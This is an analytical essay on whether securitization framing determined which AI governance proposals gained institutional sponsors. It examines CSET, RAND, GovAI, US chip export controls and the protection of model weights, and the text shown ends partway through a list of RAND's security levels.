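# Securitization and which AI governance proposals gain institutional sponsors

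## What securitization is, and how to tell whether it selects AI proposals

Securitization is the process by which an issue comes to count as a security threat that justifies priority or exceptional measures. Scholars of international relations developed the idea and have used it to study migration, drug trafficking, climate change and, more recently, artificial intelligence. It matters for AI governance, the study of how institutions can steer the development and use of AI, because a proposal does little until some institution takes it up. One claim is that proposals about weapons, espionage and rival states found backers in bodies close to defense and intelligence, while proposals about sharing AI's economic gains, the public's say in how companies build AI, or how AI shifts power did not. Testing this claim requires an account of how issues become security matters, a record of the field's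 early proposals, and some measure of backing.

### How an issue becomes a security matter

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave securitization theory its standard form in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Their approach, known as the Copenhagen School, starts from the claim that calling something a security matter is itself an act, like making a promise or naming a ship.

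A securitizing actor, typically a political leader or a senior official, declares an existential threat to a referent object, which is the thing the actor wants to protect, most often a state. In this declaration, called the securitizing move, the actor asks an audience to accept exceptional measures, such as secrecy or a departure from ordinary procedure, that the audience would otherwise refuse. However alarming the speech, the move succeeds only if the audience agrees, in which case the issue leaves normal politics and the actor faces fewer constraints. Stritzel (2007), who finds several internal tensions in the theory, quotes a later definition by Buzan and Wæver in which the aim is "to enable a call for urgent and exceptional measures".

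This sequence can occur even if the threat isn't real. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) point out that a successful securitization shows that a portrayal persuaded people, but not whether the state's survival was ever in doubt. The fact that somebody profited from describing a danger in security terms is also not evidence that the danger is imaginary. A person can think the theft of AI models is a grave problem and still ask whether saying so helped to win a budget.

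The audience is the least developed part of the theory, and for AI proposals it is the part that matters most. In the 1998 book, securitization succeeds only if the audience accepts the argument, but the only sign of acceptance it gives is that the argument should "gain enough resonance" to make emergency steps legitimate. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, reviews attempts to find a better indicator. Jackson, who studied the trafficking of people and narcotics in post-Soviet Central Asia, used a change of policy. But policies change by degrees, so someone still has to decide how much change is enough. Roe separated the audience's moral support from its formal mandate, using the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003 as an example. Tony Blair did not win over public opinion but still obtained the agreement of Parliament. The review itself recommends looking for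 the "enabling audience", the one whose assent empowers somebody to act.

The enabling audience for an AI proposal is more likely to be a ministry with a budget line, a legislative committee, or a foundation that can pay six researchers for three years, and will seldom be the public. Such bodies leave records when they agree to something, so their assent is easier to observe than resonance. *'Securitization' revisited* also warns that the literature is heavily weighted towards successful cases, and so covers how success increases an actor's power in far more depth than how often the move fails.

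A second group of scholars, whom reviewers sometimes call the Paris School, doubts that speeches are the main way issues become security issues. Its central figure, Didier Bigo, holds that security need not be about survival or urgency and that routine bureaucratic decisions largely produce it. *Security Practices* (Balzacq, Basaran, Bigo and colleagues, 2010), a joint statement of this view, describes a field of professionals (police, soldiers, customs and border officers, intelligence services, and the private firms that supply them) who share habits, tools and a sense of what a threat looks like. When an issue reaches them, they handle it in their usual way, and nobody has to declare an emergency. Basaran's example is the airport waiting zone, which looks like an exceptional measure but was created by ordinary legislation.

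In Bigo's account, some interpretations of a problem can disappear without anyone refuting them. The same professionals came to handle migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking, and the four began to look like one continuous problem. Interpretations that stressed social inequality or global injustice lost their place. Academics and other experts often belong to such a professional field, and their membership gives its knowledge scientific standing. Joining the field also has requirements, and for a policy researcher one is plausibly having to argue in the field's own terms. If AI policy works this way, a proposal could lose its discussion of who benefits between the first draft and the first grant, even if no opponent had argued against it.

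*Moving Forward Together* (Bourbeau 2014) argues that the Copenhagen and Paris accounts are each incomplete. The Copenhagen account misses gradual intensification because it is binary, in that either there is a dramatic speech or there is no securitization. The Paris account has trouble explaining sudden change, and it offers little help in distinguishing security practices from ordinary bureaucracy. Bourbeau suggests that the two processes may combine, in either order. A speech may start securitization and routine then entrench it, or officials may already be treating an issue as a security matter when a speech justifies the existing arrangement. Where the documents survive, researchers can use their dates to tell which came first.

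*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China and finds a limit to even a combined theory. The theory explains well how talk of existential and systemic risk mobilizes attention, authority and resources for AI. It explains much less about how each system then uses them, which depends on the institutions already in place. A study of sponsors therefore has to keep following a proposal after it gains attention.

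### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

Officials often talk about danger without naming an enemy or calling for exceptional measures. In a critical reading of work on climate change, *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012) distinguishes threat-based security, which deals with the direct causes of harm, from risk politics, which deals with the conditions that make harm possible and favors long-term precaution. Corry wanted to keep risk politics out of the category of securitization. *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues, 2024), a study of Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, instead treats it as a second type of securitization. Some of the risk-oriented securitization the study found was expressed in the language of "business as usual", which suggests that the boundary with normal politics is thin.

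Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapt the resulting three-way distinction for AI and use it to code twenty-five American texts. The difference is easiest to see when all three framings are applied to the same proposal, such as one requiring developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, to let outsiders test those models before release. The wordings in the last row are invented.

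| | Threat-based framing | Risk-based framing | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | Direct harm to something valued, often from a named adversary | Conditions that could lead to harm | An issue that officials can measure, adjust and bargain over |
| What the speaker asks for | Defense, by exceptional means if necessary | Precaution, safety margins, better governance | A trade-off against other goods |
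| The testing proposal | "A hostile state will soon turn these models on our power grid. A security agency must test every one now, in secret, and be able to stop a release." | "As these models spread they may make attacks on infrastructure easier. A regulator should require tests, leave a margin for error and track incidents." | "Testing delays products and costs money, and it gives customers better information. Legislators should decide how much of it is worth the price." |

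The three versions share roughly the same policy but differ in who does the testing, who sees the results, and what the testers look for. A test for attacks on the power grid will not reveal whether a model gives worse medical advice to poor patients. So changing a proposal's framing can change its content, and anyone who tracks proposals over time has to track both.

Real documents don't always fit the table neatly. The same page may name an adversary in its first paragraph and ask for a voluntary standard in its last. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use sensible indicators: explicit threat language and urgent calls to action point to the first framing, while references to underlying causes, everyday dangers and traditional regulation point to the second. The word "security" alone doesn't show which framing a document uses, since safety regulators and generals both use it.

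The referent object, meaning the thing to be protected, matters as much as the grammar. In macrosecuritization it is larger than a state, and usually it is humanity. *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) restates the Copenhagen School's reason for expecting most securitization to happen at a lower level, between states and similar groups. Such groups readily cast one another as threats, while claims made on behalf of individuals or the whole world have difficulty finding an audience. A warning that AI could end human civilization faces this difficulty because an institution with money and legal powers usually answers to one country. A single global danger can organize many national ones, but rivalry between states can undermine the coordination that the global danger calls for. This is the central problem in the political scientist Nathan Sears's study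 of macrosecuritization. If the Copenhagen reasoning is right, warnings about a rival state should attract sponsors more easily than warnings about extinction, even though both are threat-based and extinction is the greater loss.

### The field's agenda in 2018

We can say that sponsors passed over some proposals only if we can show that those proposals existed. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018) is a convenient baseline. Allan Dafoe wrote it at the Centre for the Governance of AI, part of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, and published version 1.0 in August 2018. It lists research questions more than policies, is addressed to scholars, policymakers and philanthropists, and concentrates on extreme risks.

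The agenda has three clusters. "Technical landscape" covers what AI might become able to do, how soon, and how hard it will be to make safe. "AI politics" covers how firms, governments and publics will compete and bargain over it. "AI ideal governance" covers what those parties would build if they could cooperate. Dafoe compares the agenda to founding a city, which requires knowing the price and strength of steel, understanding the quarrels between developers and residents, and drawing a plan worth agreeing on.

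The politics cluster discusses inequality in two places. Section 4.1.1, on inequality and forms of government, is two sentences long and only recommends reviewing the existing literature. In Section 4.2, Dafoe argues that AI increases inequality. Digital products cost almost nothing to copy, which favors winner-take-all markets, and AI widens the range of products that firms can digitize. AI also displaces middle-class jobs. As income shifts from labor to capital, inequality grows, because capital ownership is more unequal than wages. Dafoe asks what the public will then demand and how this will affect the legitimacy of different models of government. Chapter 5, on international political economy, considers the effects between countries. A few firms may capture most of the value of AI services, countries without such firms may turn to "AI nationalism", and governments may undercut one another's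 taxes to attract capital, unless they can negotiate and enforce a global tax system.

Chapter 6, on international security, covers autonomous weapons, cyber-operations, the dynamics of an AI race, and ways to avoid or end such a race, including several possible international bodies. These bodies range in strength from one that would set safety standards to one that would control the dangerous materials itself.

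Section 6.2, "Control, Closing, and Securitization", takes up two paragraphs of that chapter. In the first, Dafoe observes that researchers do basic AI research in the open, because they want recognition and share an ethos of scientific openness, while the closed work inside companies tends to apply existing techniques. This could change if people come to see AI as catastrophically dangerous, or as a strategic military or even just economic asset. Dafoe adds that, to the extent that a race is likely and a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, it would arguably be better for the leaders to keep their capabilities from spreading. In the second paragraph, he asks which models exist for closing research, or assets such as computing power, and what their pros and cons are; when the state would step in, and when it should; and how likely AI development is to be securitized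 before transformative capabilities arrive, how that might happen, and what companies could do about it. He doesn't answer these questions. He defines "securitized" as "treated as a matter of national security", which is narrower than the Copenhagen School's usage and would exclude an appeal to the safety of humanity.

At the end of chapter 5, Dafoe says that research on political economy matters most while AI brings no strategic military benefit. Once AI does bring one, Dafoe expects security reasoning to override economic concerns, or at least strongly influence them. This comes close to the claim under test, though it is a forecast about states and doesn't cover research grants or government offices. It does show that someone in the field expected security to crowd out economics before most of the relevant institutions existed.

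The third cluster covers common values, institutions that could resist both totalitarian capture and the tyranny of the majority, and who should be entitled to make which decisions by what voting rules. It includes at least one concrete idea, which is that committing everyone to redistribute the wealth AI creates may be easier now, before anyone knows who will own it. Dafoe calls this cluster the least developed, both in the document and among people working on AI governance.

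That admission complicates any later comparison. In 2018 the questions about ideal governance were already further from usable policy than the questions about security, and the agenda introduces international security with the words "potentially most importantly". If proposals on distribution and legitimacy later lacked sponsors, one reason may be that few people had developed them into a form that a ministry could adopt. The agenda shows that the field was aware of these topics, but not that they started on an equal footing with security.

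### Sponsors, and the security filter as a testable claim

Call a body an institutional sponsor of a proposal if it commits staff, money or legal authority to carrying the proposal forward. Favorable mentions in speeches do not count, and neither do open letters, however many people sign them. Sponsorship then comes in three levels:

1. Funded research: somebody pays for people to work on the proposal.
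2. An official programme or remit: a public body has the job of pursuing it.
3. A binding rule: the law requires someone to do what the proposal says.

The scale ranks kinds of commitment, not their size or quality. A rule that nobody enforces sits at level 3, above a well-run research center at level 1, so a proposal's level always needs some description beside it. Many of the sponsors are defense-adjacent bodies, meaning bodies outside the armed forces whose mandate, staff or audience comes largely from defense, intelligence or national security. A think tank can be one, as can a civilian office in a commerce ministry run by former intelligence officers.

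The proposals that supposedly went without sponsors are of three kinds. Distributional proposals, such as Dafoe's global tax system, concern who receives the income and other gains from AI. Legitimacy proposals concern who has the right to decide how AI is built and used, and by what procedure. Structural proposals concern harms that arise from incentives and the distribution of power, with no single accident or attacker behind them. Some structural problems can also be treated as security problems. For example, a race in which every competitor cuts corners on safety is structural, and Dafoe put it in the security chapter. A structural proposal can therefore reach a defense-adjacent sponsor with very little rewording, whereas a tax proposal would need a lot.

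The security filter is the hypothesis that a security framing raises a proposal's chance of gaining an institutional sponsor. Because the hypothesis is about probabilities, one success for an ordinary consumer-protection rule would not refute it, nor would one for export controls establish it. Threat-based framing is the clearest kind of security framing. Risk-based framing is an intermediate case, and counting every mention of risk as security would make the hypothesis nearly impossible to refute.

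The clearest evidence against the claim that securitization selects AI proposals would be that proposals framed in the language of risk management or normal politics reached level 2 or 3 about as often as comparable proposals framed in the language of threat. Security-framed proposals that stalled would also count against it, and they deserve a deliberate search because researchers tend to study successes. If a sponsor had already committed itself when the security language appeared, the language cannot have caused that commitment, though it may have helped to keep or enlarge it. This is Bourbeau's second sequence, in which discourse follows an existing practice and justifies it.

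A correlation between security language and sponsorship would not show that the language attracted the sponsors, because proposals about weapons and rival states differ from proposals about sharing income in more than their wording. The security proposals may burden powerful companies less, rely on legal powers that a government already holds, or be closer to finished. Dafoe advised researchers that questions are more likely to be neglected when they do not directly serve some actor's profit or power, and a similar explanation could account for the correlation without any theory of securitization. The best comparison would hold the proposal fixed and vary only the framing. Such cases are rare, but some come close, as when the same people put forward much the same idea under two descriptions, or when a government keeps a program and changes its stated purpose.

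The filter could work in two ways, each leaving different traces in the documents. Under selection, sponsors pick proposals that were already framed as security. The security argument should then be there from the start, before the authors had any contact with the sponsor, and those who wrote other proposals should have gone on writing as before and gone unfunded. Under translation, authors rewrite their proposals in security terms to win sponsors. In that case, an earlier text should make the case on other grounds, such as fairness or public accountability, and a later one should ask for something similar in the name of national security, with the change coming around the time a new funder or government appears.

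Selection would look doubtful if sponsors regularly adopted proposals that contained no security argument. Translation would look doubtful if authors kept the same wording across years and audiences, or if they made the security argument before any sponsor wanted one. Authors may also have rewritten their proposals and gained nothing by it, which would mean that translation happened but security framing did not improve a proposal's chances of adoption. Sometimes the sponsor adds the security argument after adopting a proposal that its authors had framed differently. That would be securitization by routine, much as the Paris School describes it, and it would support neither selection nor translation.

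Company lobbying shows how hard the two are to separate. In 2025 the US government invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how thoroughly the large AI companies adopted the language of national security in their replies. Amazon wrote that "our economic and national security interests are best served by" policies favoring technological dynamism and open markets. A technology company has commercial reasons to want open markets with or without a rival state, so this looks like translation, but it could equally be what Amazon's policy staff believe. If Amazon had earlier made the same request on purely commercial grounds, to an administration less preoccupied with China, that would be some evidence of translation.

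## The Center for Security and Emerging Technology: AI policy research built for a security audience

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy, an American philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, awarded Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch a think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser 2019) announced the grant on 28 February. Georgetown called CSET the largest center in the United States focused on AI and policy. This is level 1 sponsorship, funded research, on an unusual scale. Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, describes the grant as large compared with the funder's earlier individual grants.

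CSET's history can show why a funder worried about catastrophic risks from AI paid for a security institute, and how that choice affected the range of topics studied. Because CSET was a security institute from the start, its history can't show advocates rewording an existing proposal to win a sponsor.

The grant page names seven colleagues of Jason Matheny, the founding director, and five of these eight people had held government posts in intelligence, defense or homeland security. Matheny had run IARPA, the US intelligence community's research organization, and was a member of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. Dewey Murdick had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security. William Hannas had been a senior CIA analyst of Chinese science and technology. Jamie Baker had served on the National Security Council and spent fifteen years as a judge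 on the appeals court for the armed forces, and Michael Sulmeyer had directed cyber policy planning in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. A sixth, Tessa Baker, had consulted for several agencies in these fields. The other two were Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cybersecurity and statecraft, and Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst who had studied Chinese AI in Beijing as an affiliate of the Oxford center that published Dafoe's 2018 agenda.

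Open Philanthropy made two further grants in 2021, $8 million in January and $38.92 million in August, bringing its three awards to about $102 million. CSET gave the August increase as $42 million and the total for 2019 to 2025 as more than $100 million, which is true with either figure. By the August grant, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. Other donors gave much less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* grant of March 2022, for work on AI and cybersecurity, was $3 million over three years.

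### Why the funder chose a security audience

Open Philanthropy expected governments to make large spending or regulatory decisions about AI, and thought the outcome would depend on the quality of the advice they received. Drawing on *Technology Roulette*, a report by former Secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig, it thought national security and foreign policy officials concentrated too much on technological superiority. In this view, a technological lead does not guarantee security, because it does not reduce accidents or deal with what Danzig calls emergent effects, which are properties of a whole system that cannot be found in any single component. Danzig's historical example is the First World War. For AI, Open Philanthropy had in mind arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, where a state attacks early for fear of losing the chance. It ranked accidents and emergent effects among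 the most important risks from advanced AI and thought that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make them much worse.

This is hard to read as a securitizing move. There is no enemy or call for exceptional measures on the grant page, and its concern with accidents and background conditions is closer to risk-based framing. An arms race is also a structural problem, so the funder was, in part, paying to bring a structural argument to people likely to think of AI as a contest. Its inquiries before making the grant fit that reading. It spoke to leaders in defense, intelligence and policymaking about Matheny and concluded that they respected him. It also believed that he was unusually attentive to the risks of new technologies and shared its interest in doing as much good as possible with limited money.

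But CSET's goals differed somewhat from the funder's reasons. The same page lists three goals: to assess technology around the world, particularly in "countries of interest to U.S. policy communities"; to write reports and briefings with practical options; and to train people for policy jobs. None mentions accidents or arms races, and a center could meet all three while helping officials pursue the superiority that Danzig warned about. The Paris School would expect some drift in that direction whatever the founders intended.

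Open Philanthropy recorded several reservations about the grant. Advice about advanced AI might be premature because people understood the technology so poorly. CSET might cause harm by drawing attention to the link between security and AI and prompting regulation too early, although the funder thought CSET shared its caution. A new organization would also face unforeseen problems. Finally, the case for the grant rested heavily on Matheny, so the funder would have to reconsider its support if he left. The concern about attention comes closest to a concern about securitization, but the funder feared early regulation and did not list the possibility that a security institute might crowd out other ways of thinking about AI. Matheny did leave, and Murdick was director by the time of the $42 million announcement. The funder renewed its support for CSET and later supported Matheny's next institution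 as well.

CSET's publications contain some of the moderation the funder hoped for. One line of research assumes that AI systems are "failure-prone, unreliable, and opaque" and studies testing, auditing and standards. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a CSET report of June 2024, used dozens of Chinese-language journal articles to show that China's own defense experts saw serious technical obstacles. Findings like this can reduce the pressure to race. In September 2026 CSET's Andrew Lohn argued in *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* that winning the AI race does not guarantee any economic, social or military benefit. This is close to Danzig's point, but Lohn's remedy is a better "theory of victory", which still treats AI as a contest.

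Other CSET work assumes a contest with China. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) prominently features a study of nearly 3,000 Chinese defense contract awards related to AI, and a conference based partly on that study, where the chairman of the House China Committee gave the keynote. CSET's first spring symposium was titled "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition". In *Foreign Policy*, CSET researchers warned that unless American policy adapts, the country may face a better-armed Chinese military with closer ties to civilian innovation. This is threat-based framing with a named adversary. The original grant looks much more like an attempt to moderate a security community than to securitize AI, but the institution it created now does some of both. Its publications alone don't show whether officials became more careful as a result.

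### What CSET took up from the 2018 agenda

CSET divides its work into ten research lines: Applications, Assessment, Biotech, Compete, CyberAI, Data, Peer Watch, Regions, Supply Chains and Workforce. Comparing them with the nine numbered chapters of Dafoe's agenda gives a rough measure of what CSET covers.

| Chapters of the 2018 agenda | Nearest CSET research lines | Topics without a line of their own |
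|---|---|---|
| 1–2. Technical possibilities; AI progress | Data, Regions, Supply Chains, Peer Watch | Long-range forecasting |
| 3. AI safety | Assessment | |
| 4. Domestic and mass politics | Workforce, in part | Inequality, redistribution, public opinion |
| 5. International political economy | Compete, Supply Chains, Workforce | Taxation, and which countries capture the gains |
| 6. International security | Applications, CyberAI, Biotech | International bodies that could end a race |
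| 7–9. Values, institutions, positive visions | None | The whole cluster on ideal governance |

Six of the nine chapters have at least a partial counterpart, but the three on ideal governance have none. No line has ethics in its title, although Georgetown promised in its launch announcement that the ethical implications of new technology in international security would be a key focus.

Where CSET's work partly matches the agenda, it often covers the same subject but addresses a different question. Dafoe asked what happens to inequality when AI displaces workers, whereas CSET's Workforce research examines whether the United States has enough AI talent, particularly for national security jobs. CSET's annual report describes the team's subject as labor markets "critical to U.S. competitiveness and security". Dafoe also worried about surveillance and repression under any form of government, but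 CSET's work covers these topics mostly as facts about China, for instance in a translated guide that urges Chinese governments to use AI models for surveillance. The Hewlett Foundation, in a $275,000 grant of October 2024, listed the future of work among the areas where CSET would explore "how AI impacts security". A security institute evidently could study economic subjects, but it tended to treat them as questions about national strength.

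CSET's publication record is a useful check on its stated research lines. Of ten successive entries from mid-2024 in CSET's *Reports*, five were about China or American defense and intelligence, one was about biosecurity, one responded to a Commerce Department inquiry, and three were about AI governance in general. Those three covered the use of existing legal powers to govern AI, principles for regulators, and the meaning of terms such as fairness and accountability in policy documents. The ten newest entries that CSET listed in September 2026 were five translations of Chinese government documents, two reports on military uses of software and AI, Lohn's report on competition, one on workers for chip factories, and one on scientific data. No entry in either group was about who receives the income from AI. Twenty entries out of several hundred can't establish a trend, but the three governance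 reports show that CSET's security mandate allowed work on ordinary regulatory questions.

The way CSET staff argue for regulation may show some translation into security terms. The 2024 report on existing legal powers based its case on safe development and deployment. In 2025, three CSET researchers wrote in *The Hill* that a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws would stifle innovation and endanger national security. The authors and the proposals differ, so this doesn't establish that one argument was rewritten as the other. Still, the three researchers could easily have defended state regulation on the grounds of consumer protection or states' right to govern themselves, and they chose national security.

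CSET is a security research institute, and its charter never covered taxes or public consent, so the absence of such proposals from its work does not show that it rejected them. The test of the security filter is whether the same funder put comparable money into bodies with a wider remit.

### Following Matheny to RAND

Matheny went from CSET to the White House and then became president of the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organization with long-standing ties to the US military. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, citing his record in intelligence, at CSET and in the White House. He used the money to start a training program in technology policy and a research fund on "emerging technology and security priorities".

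More gifts followed on the same terms. Good Ventures, a foundation that worked with Open Philanthropy, lists $10.5 million in October 2023 under *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, which Matheny divided between the training program, the research fund, RAND's graduate school and a new center for China studies. It also lists $2.5 million in April 2024 under *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* and $2.5 million in May 2025 under *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. Open Philanthropy made a gift in July 2024 and later gave another $6 million, which Matheny assigned to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Excluding the July 2024 gift, the five gifts total $27 million.

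The terms of these gifts complicate the security explanation. At RAND, the funder let Matheny choose the projects, so its trust in him may explain the money just as well as any preference for security topics does. But that trust rested largely on his career in national security, and he chose projects in keeping with it. None of the gifts' stated purposes concerns how the gains from AI are distributed or the public's say in its development.

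### The Centre for the Governance of AI as a comparison

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Dafoe wrote the 2018 agenda, is the nearest thing to a control case for CSET. The two share a major funder and some people, including Toner, who sits on GovAI's board, but GovAI has a broader audience of governments and AI companies. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports spending of $11.9 million in 2025, almost double the 2024 figure, and 40 full-time staff, up from about 30. Its named funders were Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, along with many smaller donors. Open Philanthropy lists two grants to GovAI in February 2025 totaling about $3.4 million, and Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* lists another $2.8 million.

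CSET's three Open Philanthropy grants average about $14.6 million a year from 2019 to 2025. GovAI spent roughly $6 million in 2024. These figures are only loosely comparable, because the first is income from a single funder and the second is total spending, and because CSET had to build a large institution from nothing. Still, CSET had far more money for most of the period, and GovAI had begun to catch up by 2025.

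The difference in topics is clearer. GovAI lists 28 papers for 2025. Judging by their titles, three are about biological or chemical weapons, two report the opinions of the public or of local officials, and one is about sharing AI's benefits internationally. Most of the others deal with regulation, company safety practices, or AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user). Its shorter pieces include a magazine essay on sharing AI's future wealth. GovAI's economics research program estimated that large language models could directly affect 17% of the workforce's tasks in an average American company, or 47% if the company partly built them into its other software. GovAI's economists study which workers AI will affect and what would help them cope, while CSET's Workforce team studies how the country can find enough skilled people.

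Open Philanthropy's general support therefore helped pay for work on distribution at an organization that did not need to present it as security. This counts against a strong version of the filter, in which only security proposals find sponsors. It is still consistent with a weaker version, in which both kinds of work were funded but security institutions received much more money. However, recipients of general support decide how to divide it between topics, so the totals don't measure how much the funder valued each one.

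### Where the three bodies stand in 2026

CSET's funding has changed since 2021. Its largest donors in 2025 were Google.org and Craig Falls, who each gave $1 million or more, followed by a group that included Eric Schmidt and the Hewlett Foundation. The defense contractor Leidos and the chipmaker NVIDIA gave smaller sums, as did Danzig, whose argument had helped to justify the original grant. Open Philanthropy does not appear among the 2025 donors, although its earlier grants may still have been funding work. Toner became interim executive director in September 2025. For 2026, CSET chose to focus on the American and Chinese technology sectors, the responsible use of AI in national security missions, data about scientific progress, and the security and governance of the most advanced AI. Its Governance team also plans to study how good governance can strengthen "democratic competitiveness".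 In September 2026, CSET advertised for a National Security Applications of AI Research Lead to direct research on military decision-making, human judgment and control, space, and foreign militaries.

GovAI is moving toward both security and economics. Its plans for 2026 include an office in Washington, research on how states use AI for military purposes, published studies of how attackers might use AI against the electrical grid, and a larger team on economic impacts.

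RAND has gone further into economic questions than the purposes of Matheny's gifts would suggest. In November 2026, Wenger (2026) pointed out in a RAND brief, *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, that taxes on labor supply two-thirds of US federal revenue, and reviewed ways to protect the tax base if AI replaces workers. The brief treats a distributional subject as normal politics, even though RAND is a defense-adjacent body. RAND also has large research programs on health, education and families, so it could take up taxation without any change in what its security sponsors wanted. In the same month, *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma 2026) drew lessons from 26 policy games about economic disruption caused by advanced AI. Its framing is closer to a security exercise, because participants had to prepare for a period in which social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control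 might all collapse.

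## Chip export controls and the protection of model weights

Limits on China's access to advanced chips went from a research paper to a binding rule faster than most ideas in AI policy. In April 2020 Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn of CSET published *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands made the machines that advanced chip factories need. Khan and Flynn argued that if those three countries stopped selling them to China, Chinese factories would fall behind and China would have to keep buying its best chips from democracies. The National Security Commission on AI recommended tighter controls on the machines in March 2021, and Khan joined the staff of the National Security Council. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted both the machines and the most powerful chips.

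This fits selection better than translation, because the security argument was already in the 2020 paper. But US officials had pressed the Dutch government in 2019 to keep the most advanced of these machines out of China, so CSET may have supplied detail, and later staff, for something officials already wanted. The officials also went further than Khan and Flynn, who had wanted China to keep buying foreign chips.

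### What a chip control restricts

An export control usually requires a seller to get a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, before shipping a listed item to a listed place. The 2022 rules directed BIS to deny licenses by default for the most powerful chips going to China. The license requirement also covers chips made abroad with American technology, so it applies to Nvidia processors manufactured in Taiwan.

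BIS needed a definition of "powerful" that a customs lawyer could check. It multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, and set the threshold at 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs about 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the threshold. The rule covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, since training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. Nvidia responded with the A800, which was as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, and was therefore legal to sell.

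In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test and added a measure of performance per square millimeter of chip, to stop buyers from getting around the rule by combining many smaller chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose total performance score of 2,368 was just under the 2,400 at which a chip of its density would have needed a license.

The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications alongside BIS, which also enforces the controls. BIS spends $122 million a year on enforcement and has asked Congress for $301 million, according to S&P Global (2026). As of mid-July 2026, BIS had not added a company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

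### The same threat, looser and tighter rules

Officials justified the 2022 rules as a response to a threat from China, which they said would use the chips for advanced weapons and military planning, and to abuse human rights. Officials kept describing the Chinese military as the danger while the restrictions were tightened at some points and loosened at others.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
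| October 2023 | BIS closes the A800 gap with a density measure | Tighter |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule caps chip sales to most countries and requires licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models | Tighter, on paper |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a license for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | BIS rescinds the Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to comply | Looser |
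| July–August 2025 | The administration allows H20 sales, and Nvidia agrees to hand over 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025–January 2026 | The administration opens the way to sales of the much stronger H200, in return for 25% | Looser |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote use of chips in foreign data centers | Tighter |

A government that permits sales in return for a quarter of the proceeds is weighing security against revenue, which is normal politics even if the documents still call the chips a military danger. BIS justified repealing the Diffusion Rule in similar terms, saying in a statement quoted by Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* that the rule had "stifled American innovation". The security framing therefore helped create the controls but could not keep them at any particular strength.

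The November 2026 rule addresses Chinese companies' ability to rent time on American chips in countries such as Malaysia without owning them. Sellers already needed a license to supply advanced chips to any firm with a Chinese parent, wherever the subsidiary was located, as BIS confirmed on 31 May, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Lawyers told Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, that this clarified existing law more than it added to it. The new rule also requires a license for advanced chips in any data center that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licenses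 too, except for qualifying buyers headquartered in the US. The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS skipped the usual period for public comment.

The argument about China can't explain why the rule came in November, because it had been available throughout. A weakened opponent and a more hostile Congress explain the timing better. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) relays a report in *The Wall Street Journal* that called the rule "long-awaited" and linked it to a scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had stepped down days earlier. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) recounts that the reports surrounding his resignation included $12 billion in chip deals with Megaspeed, a Chinese company, and that some of those chips may have gone to China. Morrison Foerster also points to predictions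 of intense scrutiny from Congress.

It is also unclear who the sponsor was. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own rule. Whoever the sponsor was, chip controls have been at level 3, a binding rule, since 2022.

### Protecting model weights from theft

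Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but anyone who steals the weight files can run the model without paying for the training and can remove its safeguards. Chip export controls do little to stop a thief from using the model, since running it takes far fewer chips than training it.

In May 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which became the standard reference on the problem. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting a flaw in the hardware, and sorted attackers into five classes by what they can do. Each class has a matching security level:

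- SL1 should stop amateurs.
- SL2 should stop professionals who attack whatever is easy.
- SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 should stop routine operations by the leading state hackers.
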